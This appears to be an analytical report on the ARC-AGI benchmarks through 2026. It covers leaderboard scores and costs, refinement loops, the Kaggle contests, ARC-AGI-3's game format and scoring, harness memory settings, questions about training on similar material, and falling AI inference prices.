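| February 2026 | Johan Land's system | 72.9% | $38.90 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | Yes |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | "negligible" | Yes |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | slightly above earlier leaders | Yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | not given | No, OpenAI's own figure |

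The description of GPT-5.6's cost comes from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* attributes the Opus 5 comparison to ARC Prize.

In December 2025, GPT-5.2 and the start-up Poetiq's system roughly matched the lowest estimate of the human average. In February 2026, Land's system passed 66% and Deep Think passed 75%. The date when AI systems reached the human average therefore varies by only about two months, depending on which estimate is used.

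By then, the best systems also cost less than ARC Prize's human testers, or only slightly more. An average tester session produced 16 correct answers and cost ARC Prize about $195 to $230 in fees and rewards, or $12 to $14 per correct answer. Deep Think cost about $16 per solved task in February, and GPT-5.2 cost about $3.60. Most of the human cost was the fee for attending, though, and the median solving time was only 2.2 minutes.

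Scores above 90% are mostly too close to rank the models reliably. A score of 92.5% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so neither the 2.1-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 nor the 2.5-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra is convincing. Some of the remaining failures may also be due to ambiguous puzzles. The critique suggests that some tasks may have more than one reasonable answer, and cites a statement by ARC Prize that some ambiguity is deliberate. It predicted that no system would ever score above 95%, which is exactly Astra's reported score.

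### Refinement loops

Berman, Poetiq and Land got their scores by writing software that calls existing models many times, without training new ones. ARC Prize lists such systems separately as "model refinements". All three use a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a program, the software runs it on the demonstrations and reports any mistakes, and the model revises the program.

Suppose a model's first program for the puzzle above colours single cells red and pairs blue. The software runs it on both demonstrations. The first output is correct, but the second is `R . B B . R` when it should be `B . R R . B`. Given this result, the model may write a new program that reads the colours from the left of the bar, where they have also swapped. The new program passes both demonstrations, so the software applies it to the test.

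Poetiq's system works this way and combines several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes replacing the Python programs of his 2024 entry with plain English instructions. English can express a rule like "use the shapes on the left as a key" without defining every term, but a computer can't execute it directly, so a language model has to follow the instructions, which costs more and can introduce errors.

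A stronger model is more likely to get the rule right the first time, while a loop gives the same model more attempts and tells it when it has failed. Each extra round costs money. *ARC Prize 2025* gives the cleanest comparison of a model with and without a loop. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and Poetiq's loop raised the score to 54% at about 38 times the cost. The loop therefore cost about $129 for each additional task solved.

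In the same month as Poetiq's result, a better model, GPT-5.2, reached a similar score of 52.9% without an outside loop, at a sixteenth of Poetiq's cost per task. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) took Poetiq's result as a sign that progress was moving away from simply scaling models, but GPT-5.2's score is evidence against that.

The two approaches also work together. Poetiq reported 75% with GPT-5.2 at under $8 per task, though this was its own result on the public tasks. Land scored 72.9% by combining several models. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati et al., 2026) takes this score as a sign that different models solve different puzzles, so pooling them helps more than sampling one model repeatedly. That fits the earlier gains from ensembles on the first ARC-AGI, but the score doesn't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of spending $38.90 per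 task.

A loop is limited by how well it can check its answers. A program may reproduce every demonstration and still apply the wrong rule to the test, because a few examples seldom rule out all the alternatives. Outside puzzles and code, there may be nothing to check an answer against. ARC Prize described the loops it had seen as specific to one kind of task and expected providers to build more general versions into their own products.

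Reasoning models already do something similar when they generate an answer, detect a mistake and try again. On one puzzle from the first ARC-AGI, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Much of Deep Think's 84.6% in February may therefore come from refinement inside the product, but customers could get a higher score than Land's for about a third of the cost, without building anything themselves.

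ARC Prize uses the term more broadly, to include systems that revise a network's parameters or its answer instead of a written program. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, revises its answer up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### The Kaggle contests

In the 2025 Kaggle contest, each entry had 12 hours on four graphics cards to solve all 240 semi-private and private tasks, again without internet access. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or 42 cents each. If the $50 covers all 240 tasks, the budget is 21 cents each, which fits better with the 20 cents ARC Prize reports for the winner.

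NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won with 24.03% on the private tasks. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI third with 12.64%. No team came near the 85% needed to win the $700,000 grand prize. NVARC generated 103,000 synthetic puzzles by mixing concepts, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on this kind of data, and then used test-time training, as the ARChitects had in 2024. It also used components based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

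A month after the contest closed, Poetiq had the best verified score on the open leaderboard, 54%. That was 30 points above NVARC, but Poetiq spent about 150 times as much per task, so the gap is not a clean measure of commercial AI's lead over open research. Gemini 3 Pro is a fairer comparison, with 31% at 81 cents per task. It cost four times as much as NVARC, and its seven-point lead is a little over one standard error. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, a lead that is much harder to attribute to spending.

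In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) argued that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy, while better efficiency needed new ideas. Accuracy rose quickly over the following months, which supports the first claim. The claim about efficiency looks weaker now that models score above 90% at low prices.

None of these prices includes the cost of training the models, and NVARC's 20 cents also excludes the cost of generating its puzzles. The gap between the two tracks therefore reflects combined advantages in budget per task, model quality, and the developer's spending on training. The two tracks also use different hidden tasks, although ARC Prize calibrated them to be equally hard for people.

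For 2026, ARC Prize kept the ban on internet access and the requirement to publish the code. The reward for reaching 85% is now a $150,000 bonus, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. A separate $275,000 grand prize goes to the best solution write-up, which judges score on six criteria. Submissions close on 2 November, and scores are provisional until ARC Prize announces the results on 4 December.

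*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the demonstrations, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's published system, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. This suggests that the two systems solve different puzzles, and that well-guided search works better on ARC-AGI-2 than crude search.

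In September 2026, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reported about 17% on ARC-AGI-2 for a model with 75 million parameters, and 22% for a group of eight. That is close to NVARC's winning score and was achieved with far smaller networks, but it was not measured on the private tasks. Meanwhile, commercial models' scores had risen from about 50% to above 90%. By then, a larger Kaggle budget alone would probably not have let entrants match those models, because they still could not use them.

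### Practice on similar puzzles

The contest rules allowed NVARC's synthetic puzzles. ARC Prize believes commercial models were also trained on similar puzzles, mainly because Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour mapping unprompted.

That is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but weaker evidence that Google trained it to solve such puzzles, because the original tasks have been public since 2019 and a model could have learned the mapping from ordinary web pages. ARC Prize calls the effect a new type of overfitting, to a whole family of similar puzzles instead of to particular tasks. Keeping the test tasks private doesn't prevent it, and ARC Prize could not tell how many points it added to the score.

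Poetiq's results fit that account, though they don't prove it. The company said it had not trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but conceded that the underlying models might have seen them. It claimed more than 60% on the public tasks in November, and ARC Prize measured 54% on the semi-private ones. A drop of that size could be due to chance, so most of the score probably did not come from memorised answers. But practice on similar puzzles would raise both scores, so comparing them cannot detect it.

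ARC Prize still regards the improvement as real. It says reasoning models can adapt to unfamiliar tasks to some extent, provided their training covered the general subject and they can check their answers. But their training had also come to cover the grid format, so ARC Prize replaced it in ARC-AGI-3 with interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

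## ARC-AGI-3, March to December 2026

On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaced its grid puzzles with games. The best models scored below 1% at launch. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on what the harness let it retain between moves.

### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player then sees the new grid. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things and then plan how to reach the goal.

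Every game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The games rely on the same Core Knowledge as the older puzzles and contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Apart from the introductory levels, random key presses should win a level at most once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize also checked that its games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

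ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games are easier and lack many of the mechanics in the others, so practising on them should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. *ARC-AGI-3* records 2,893 attempts by 486 people across 414 candidate games, with a median attempt length of 7.4 minutes. The human score of 100% is for the testers combined, as with ARC-AGI-2.

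### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each move. The score for a completed level is

level score = [ min(1.15, human actions / AI actions) ]²

Because the ratio is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Incomplete levels score zero.

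Here is an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 132% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 100 | 16% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.71 out of a possible 15, so the system gets 31% for the game, although it completed four of the five levels. A second limit caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

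On level 1 the ratio is 1.25, which the formula caps at 1.15 and then squares to get 132%. ARC Prize's text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, which doesn't match its formula. The difference matters a little, because extra credit on one level can make up for slow play on another. Under the formula, a system with the maximum score on the first four levels could take 68% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% for the game.

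ARC Prize also stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But levels come in a fixed order, so a system stopped on level 3 also cannot attempt levels 4 and 5.

### The April rescoring

The scoring rule was stricter at launch. It compared the AI with the second-best of the ten human players and capped each level's score at 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By the April revision of its paper, ARC Prize had raised the cap and switched to the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two when the number was even.

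Suppose five people complete a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions, and a model needs 30. Under the old rule, the reference is 15 actions and the model scores 25%. Under the new rule, the reference is 20 actions and the model scores 44%.

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

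An easier rule should not lower any score, so GPT-5.4's drop suggests that something else changed too, perhaps because ARC Prize ran the model again. None of these differences means much, because a score of 0.5% across 55 games equals about a quarter of the full score on one game.

Human scores are also easy to misread. Alberto wrote that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The lower figure is plausible because some testers didn't finish, and someone who completes every level with 40% more actions than the baseline scores only 51%.

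### From 0.5% to 30%

ARC Prize had tried out the format in July 2025 with three games, described in its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). Tufa Labs won the accompanying contest with 12.58% on three hidden games. Its program used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those first. The program scored far higher than any large language model did at the launch in March 2026, although it played different games and its method was closer to informed trial and error than to working out the rules.

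The language models improved slowly at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, scored 7.8%. Within weeks, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20%, according to The Decoder.

Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human-level efficiency. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning and reported that the model translated game situations into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

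### What happens when the reasoning is deleted

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could prove mathematical conjectures and finish a Pokémon game but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's simple puzzles. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how ARC Prize's harness handled the model's memory.

For example, a model might be playing a game in which a blue block slides until it hits something. On the first turn, the model privately makes three guesses about what the right-hand key does, then presses the key to test them. The harness carries out the move and then deletes the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model receives the new grid, a record of the move and any brief note it wrote in its visible reply.

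The block has now slid all the way to a wall, which rules out two of the three guesses. But the model no longer has the guesses or the reason it pressed the key. It has to interpret the whole board again, which uses more tokens, and it may repeat the same experiment. Similarly, the model must reconstruct a six-move plan five times.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 42 grids. One level in a public game takes people around 50 moves. By the end of such a level, the model could have lost the record of how the level began and of what it had observed on earlier levels.

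A model can get around some of this by writing its guesses and plans in the visible reply. ARC Prize tells the model in the prompt that the harness will carry the whole reply to the next turn, but GPT-5.6 Sol wrote only short notes. OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages, which stay in the conversation in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. That training did little to encourage the habit of writing everything down.

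### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI reran the games with retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, and compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it didn't have to restart its reasoning before each move. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

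These scores are not comparable with the 7.8% and 30.2% scores, which come from the harder semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score was a little under 60% of its public score. If that ratio held with the new settings, 38.3% on the public games would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private ones, which is below Opus 5's score. This is a rough guess, but it shows why the comparison doesn't support the headline.

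### GPT-6 Astra

By September, ARC Prize was testing with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
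|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. The squared penalty therefore affects leading models' scores less than it seems to, and the scores mostly reflect how many levels the models complete.

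Astra also took much better notes than earlier models. In a game with adjustable coloured bars, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step stands for a colour. This shorthand probably helped it with the Standard harness, where it could keep only its notes.

In its paper, ARC Prize had defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency, on average, across all the private games, which the system has never seen. Astra met this standard on the 55 semi-private games, but only with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

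The best run, by Astra, cost about $342 per game. That is roughly 20 to 27 times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, who got about $12.78 per game attempted plus $5 for each one completed. ARC Prize considers the electricity a human brain would use a closer comparison, and priced it at 0.067 cents per game. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Astra's price has to cover chips, staff and any profit as well as electricity.

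### Why more thinking cost less

With the Provider Adapter, the cost fell at each higher effort setting and was 26% lower at "max" than at "none". The saving most likely came from using fewer moves. It can't have come from stopping early, because Astra completed nearly everything at every setting.

The harness resends the game's history with every move, so each move costs money even if the model reasons very little. At Astra's list prices, resending a 40,000-token history would cost $0.40 per move. Writing 1,000 tokens per move would add $0.05, so a 200-move game would cost $90. Writing 4,000 tokens per move would add $0.20, but if the model then needed only 100 moves, the game would cost $60. Providers often charge less for text they have already processed, and a large enough discount would make the 200-move game the cheaper one in this example.

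Failing a level can also cost more than solving it. On a level with a baseline of 40 actions, a model that understands the game might need 40 actions, while one that doesn't can take 200 before ARC Prize stops it. This probably explains much of the saving with the Standard harness, where maximum effort cost little more than half as much as "medium" and scored 24 points higher.

The "low" run doesn't fit the pattern, since it cost less than "medium" and scored only 17.5%. Perhaps it got stuck early in many games and never reached the later levels, which would have cost more. More strangely, "none" scored twice as high as "low". With private reasoning turned off, Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. That would also help explain why the "none" run was the most expensive, because long replies lengthen the history. ARC Prize gives no explanation, and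 these are single runs.

In the "none" row, switching to the Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. With no private reasoning there should be little to retain, so most of that gain probably came from compaction. ARC Prize turned on reasoning retention and compaction together, so its results can't confirm this.

### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize argues for a minimal harness because scores achieved with an elaborate one partly measure the ingenuity of its designers. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of a public game without help and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The researchers had built the harness around three public games, and its strategies worked on some new games but not others.

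The self-reported results on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* vary just as much. In May, ARC Prize entered a general-purpose agent harness with memory and code tools, which scored 5.2% on the public games for $2,912. A system with six specialised roles and a shared workspace scored 38.1% for $18,000, and another entry scored 63.1% for $4,788. ARC Prize also entered a harness with as much built-in human knowledge as possible, which scored 95.3%.

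Retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of ARC-AGI-3's format. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always tests a model together with its settings, and that the fairest settings are the ones customers use. Chollet largely accepted this in July. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but said that general settings were fair if every API customer could use them and their developer had not created them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that different companies' models would then be tested under different conditions, but found this acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the costs.

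There was also a dispute over whether the July comparison was fair. According to The Decoder, it centered on whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the interface would account for some of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has the better argument about the human comparison. ARC Prize's testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and nobody would expect a person to play well after losing that memory every turn. The models could write notes and the testers had no notepad, but a model with the Standard harness has to use its notes in place of that memory.

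The Standard harness is still more useful for comparing companies, because nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries forward, and another company's features may work quite differently. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the minimal conditions. It now publishes both scores. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier 7.8% and 30.2%, but even on that measure the best score doubled in less than two months.

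Astra can also do more with tools. In PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols, and then checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools combined.

### Did the models practise?

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC Prize had published the format and has not explained the jump. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar games, rewarding it for exploring, finding rules and recovering from mistakes. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to cover only systems not specially prepared for the benchmark, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

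The best outside evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model. It improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5% to 30.2%. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

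Ning says this pattern fits training on data from the genre, but notes that Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The model knew the rules before its first move, which suggests that it recognised the type of game, although it could have learned common mechanics from ordinary writing about video games. The lower score in the unfamiliar game is more worrying because better general reasoning should have helped most there, but this is only one game.

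The difference in the size of the gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC-AGI-3's scoring turns moderate improvements in ability into large increases in score. A model that goes from five times the human number of actions to twice the human number raises its score on that level from 4% to 25%. A model that gets past a difficult level can also start earning points on the next, which has more weight. Unless Witness has an equally steep scoring rule, the same improvement in ability would raise scores less there.

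ARC Prize's hidden games also include many mechanics that the public ones lack, so a model would have had to learn something fairly general from practising. The gains are therefore more than memorisation, but they could reflect either better reasoning in general or skill at this kind of game. The same doubt applies to Astra, which OpenAI also released after the format became public. Testing both models on several unfamiliar types of game would be more informative than another score on ARC-AGI-3.

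### The 2026 contest and what comes next

ARC Prize's 2026 Kaggle contest offers a total of $2 million in prizes across its ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2 tracks. ARC Prize awarded the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, worth $37,500, for entries submitted by 30 June. Tufa Labs, which had won the preview contest a year earlier, took first place with a program called The Duck. The program uses a small open language model rather than a network that predicts which moves will change the picture. The model stores the game's state in Python variables, writes code to examine it, then makes a move and looks at the result.

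After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how a future benchmark could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version makes further improvements. Both would be harder to score than a game with a fixed goal, which can be scored by counting moves.

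## The falling price of a given score and the rising price of the best score

In December 2024, o3-preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $4,560 per task. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task. The cost fell by a factor of about 8,800 in 14 months, halving roughly once a month. On other benchmarks, the cost of a given score has fallen more slowly, by a factor of about five to ten a year. Meanwhile, the models that set new records have mostly become more expensive to run.

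### ARC-AGI-1 after o3

The table lists some of the steps, all with scores of at least 87.5%.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task | Fall since o3-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 87.5% | about $44 | 100-fold |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 390-fold |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 8,800-fold |
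| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 | 230,000-fold |

The Deep Think price of $44.26 is presumed and comes from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from an ARC Prize announcement that Willison quotes. The last row is from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), which rounds the price to the nearest cent, so the price could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 180,000 to 300,000.

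ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice that amount in December 2025, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about a tenth of what people were paid two months later. AI therefore became cheaper than people at this level of accuracy by February 2026 at the latest. At about 75% accuracy, AI was already cheaper in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro reached that score for $0.49 per task.

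If we count only the 30 seconds or so that a person spends on a puzzle, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro's $0.52 works out to $62 an hour, more than most people earn. DeepSeek's 2 cents works out to $2.40 an hour, so even on this stricter comparison, AI was clearly cheaper by July 2026.

### Why ARC-AGI-1 exaggerates the trend

ARC Prize used other models' prices per token to estimate the cost of o3-preview, and its three estimates for the larger run range from about $3,400 to $34,000 per task. The price has therefore fallen by a factor of between about 6,500 and 65,000 to reach $0.52. Other writers still use the older estimates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the larger run at about $3,000 per task, and *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* lists the smaller run at $200, which is based on the highest of the three price levels.

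The choice of starting point matters even more. The six-sample run scored 75.7% for $26. Gemini 3 Pro matched that score 11 months later at 1/53 of the price, and by July 2026 DeepSeek had beaten it at 1/1,300 of the price. Both work out to a fall of roughly 80-fold a year. Starting from the larger run's $4,560, the same DeepSeek result gives about 2,000-fold a year, and starting from GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 in December 2025, it gives about 20,000-fold. An annual rate calculated from two hand-picked models therefore depends mostly on which models are picked.

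Training on the format also complicates the comparison. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC tasks, and ARC Prize thought even the released o3 had probably had some indirect exposure to them, because the puzzles are public. A model trained on thousands of grid puzzles may find a rule quickly, where a model without that training would need a long search. The developer pays for this training once, and the cost per task excludes it. Some of the apparent saving may therefore be money that developers now spend before the test.

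A cheap model that matches an old record on ARC-AGI-1 may be much weaker on other benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists an October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5, which scored three points higher on ARC-AGI-1, got 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3.

The price of a given score has still fallen steeply. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 48.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for about 3 cents a task, and eight months later DeepSeek scored 89% for 2 cents. Both were commercial models with list prices, so neither figure relies on another model's price. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 a task in December 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% the following July for 4 cents, almost 50 times less.

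### Token prices and task prices

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published a widely cited study of prices across several benchmarks in 2025. For a given score on a benchmark, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, they tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach it. The price of that GPT-4 score fell about 40-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the results across all the benchmarks and scores as falls of about 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

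These are prices per token, but the cost of answering a question also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Suppose last year's model cost $10 per million tokens and needed 2,000 tokens for a question, while this year's costs $0.20 per million and reasons for 20,000 tokens. The price per token has fallen 50-fold, but the cost of answering the question has fallen only fivefold, from 2 cents to 0.4 cents.

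The cost per task can rise even when the token price stays the same. Google sold Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 at the same price per token as its predecessor, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost about 40% more per task, at $0.58. The new model produced 30% more output, an average of 48,000 tokens per task, and took more turns on tasks with many steps. At $3.75 per million output tokens, the output accounts for about $0.18 of the $0.58. Most of the rest is presumably the cost of rereading the task's history on every turn. The model also scored three points higher than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index.

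Google had discounted both models until the end of the year. This is another reason to be careful with price trends, because a temporary discount looks the same as technical progress in a table of prices.

### A regression on benchmark prices

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT avoided the token problem by calculating what each model would cost to run on a whole benchmark. They took token prices from old copies of Artificial Analysis's website, using the lowest price any provider charged, and multiplied them by the number of tokens Epoch AI recorded for each model. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. They also used a set of mock papers for the AIME, an American school mathematics contest.

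They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

The logit is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts about as much as going from 50% to 68%. The b₁ term accounts for better models costing more, so b₂ measures how the price of the same score changes each year. With base-10 logarithms, a b₂ of −0.73 means the price falls by a factor of 10^0.73, or about 5.3, every year.

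The main results use only frontier models, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a five- to tenfold fall in price each year. At 5.3-fold a year, the price of a given GPQA score halves about every five months. The SWE-bench estimate is too uncertain to be very useful because its interval includes no fall in price.

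The fall in price is steeper when only frontier models are counted, partly because a new model that is expensive for its score drops out of the sample while a cheap one stays in. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the yearly fall is 4.6-fold on the frontier but only 1.2-fold across all models, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The researchers suggest that developers of the other models were aiming at something else, such as speed. The frontier figure is right for a buyer who always switches to the best deal, but applies less to someone who stays with the same supplier. The researchers also left out cases where a model's price rose because cheap providers had stopped offering it. This makes sense for measuring technical progress, but it ignores a price increase that some users faced.

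The estimates are lower than most of Epoch AI's because Gundlach and colleagues counted tokens, started their data a year later (after what may have been an unusually fast early period), and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

### Faster falls for higher scores

Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond scores into bands and found that the price of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI had found a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that developers may have made more use, in capable models, of techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model's network for each token.

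ARC-AGI-1 illustrates another, simpler explanation. The first model to reach a high score is often very expensive because its developer cared more about the record than the cost. Ordinary models then reach the same score within a year or so. The fall in a high score's price is therefore measured from that inflated starting point, whereas measurement for a low score began long ago, after the easy savings had already been made. If this is right, the price of any particular score shouldn't keep falling 31-fold a year for long.

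Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass measures the expected price of one correct answer. Gundlach and colleagues report that it fell 24.5-fold a year on a 500-problem subset of MATH but only 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024. The method may explain some of this difference, because it uses a human expert's fee whenever that is the cheapest way to get a problem solved.

Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. Models can solve five of them at $0.10 each, and an expert charges $10 for each of the others, so the average cost per problem is $5.05. If the price of using the models falls tenfold, the average drops only to $5.005, because almost all of it is the expert's fees. If the models instead learn to solve four more problems at the old price, the average drops to $1.09. The cost-of-pass for a hard benchmark depends mainly on which problems models can solve, so it can fall slowly even when AI prices are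 falling quickly.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

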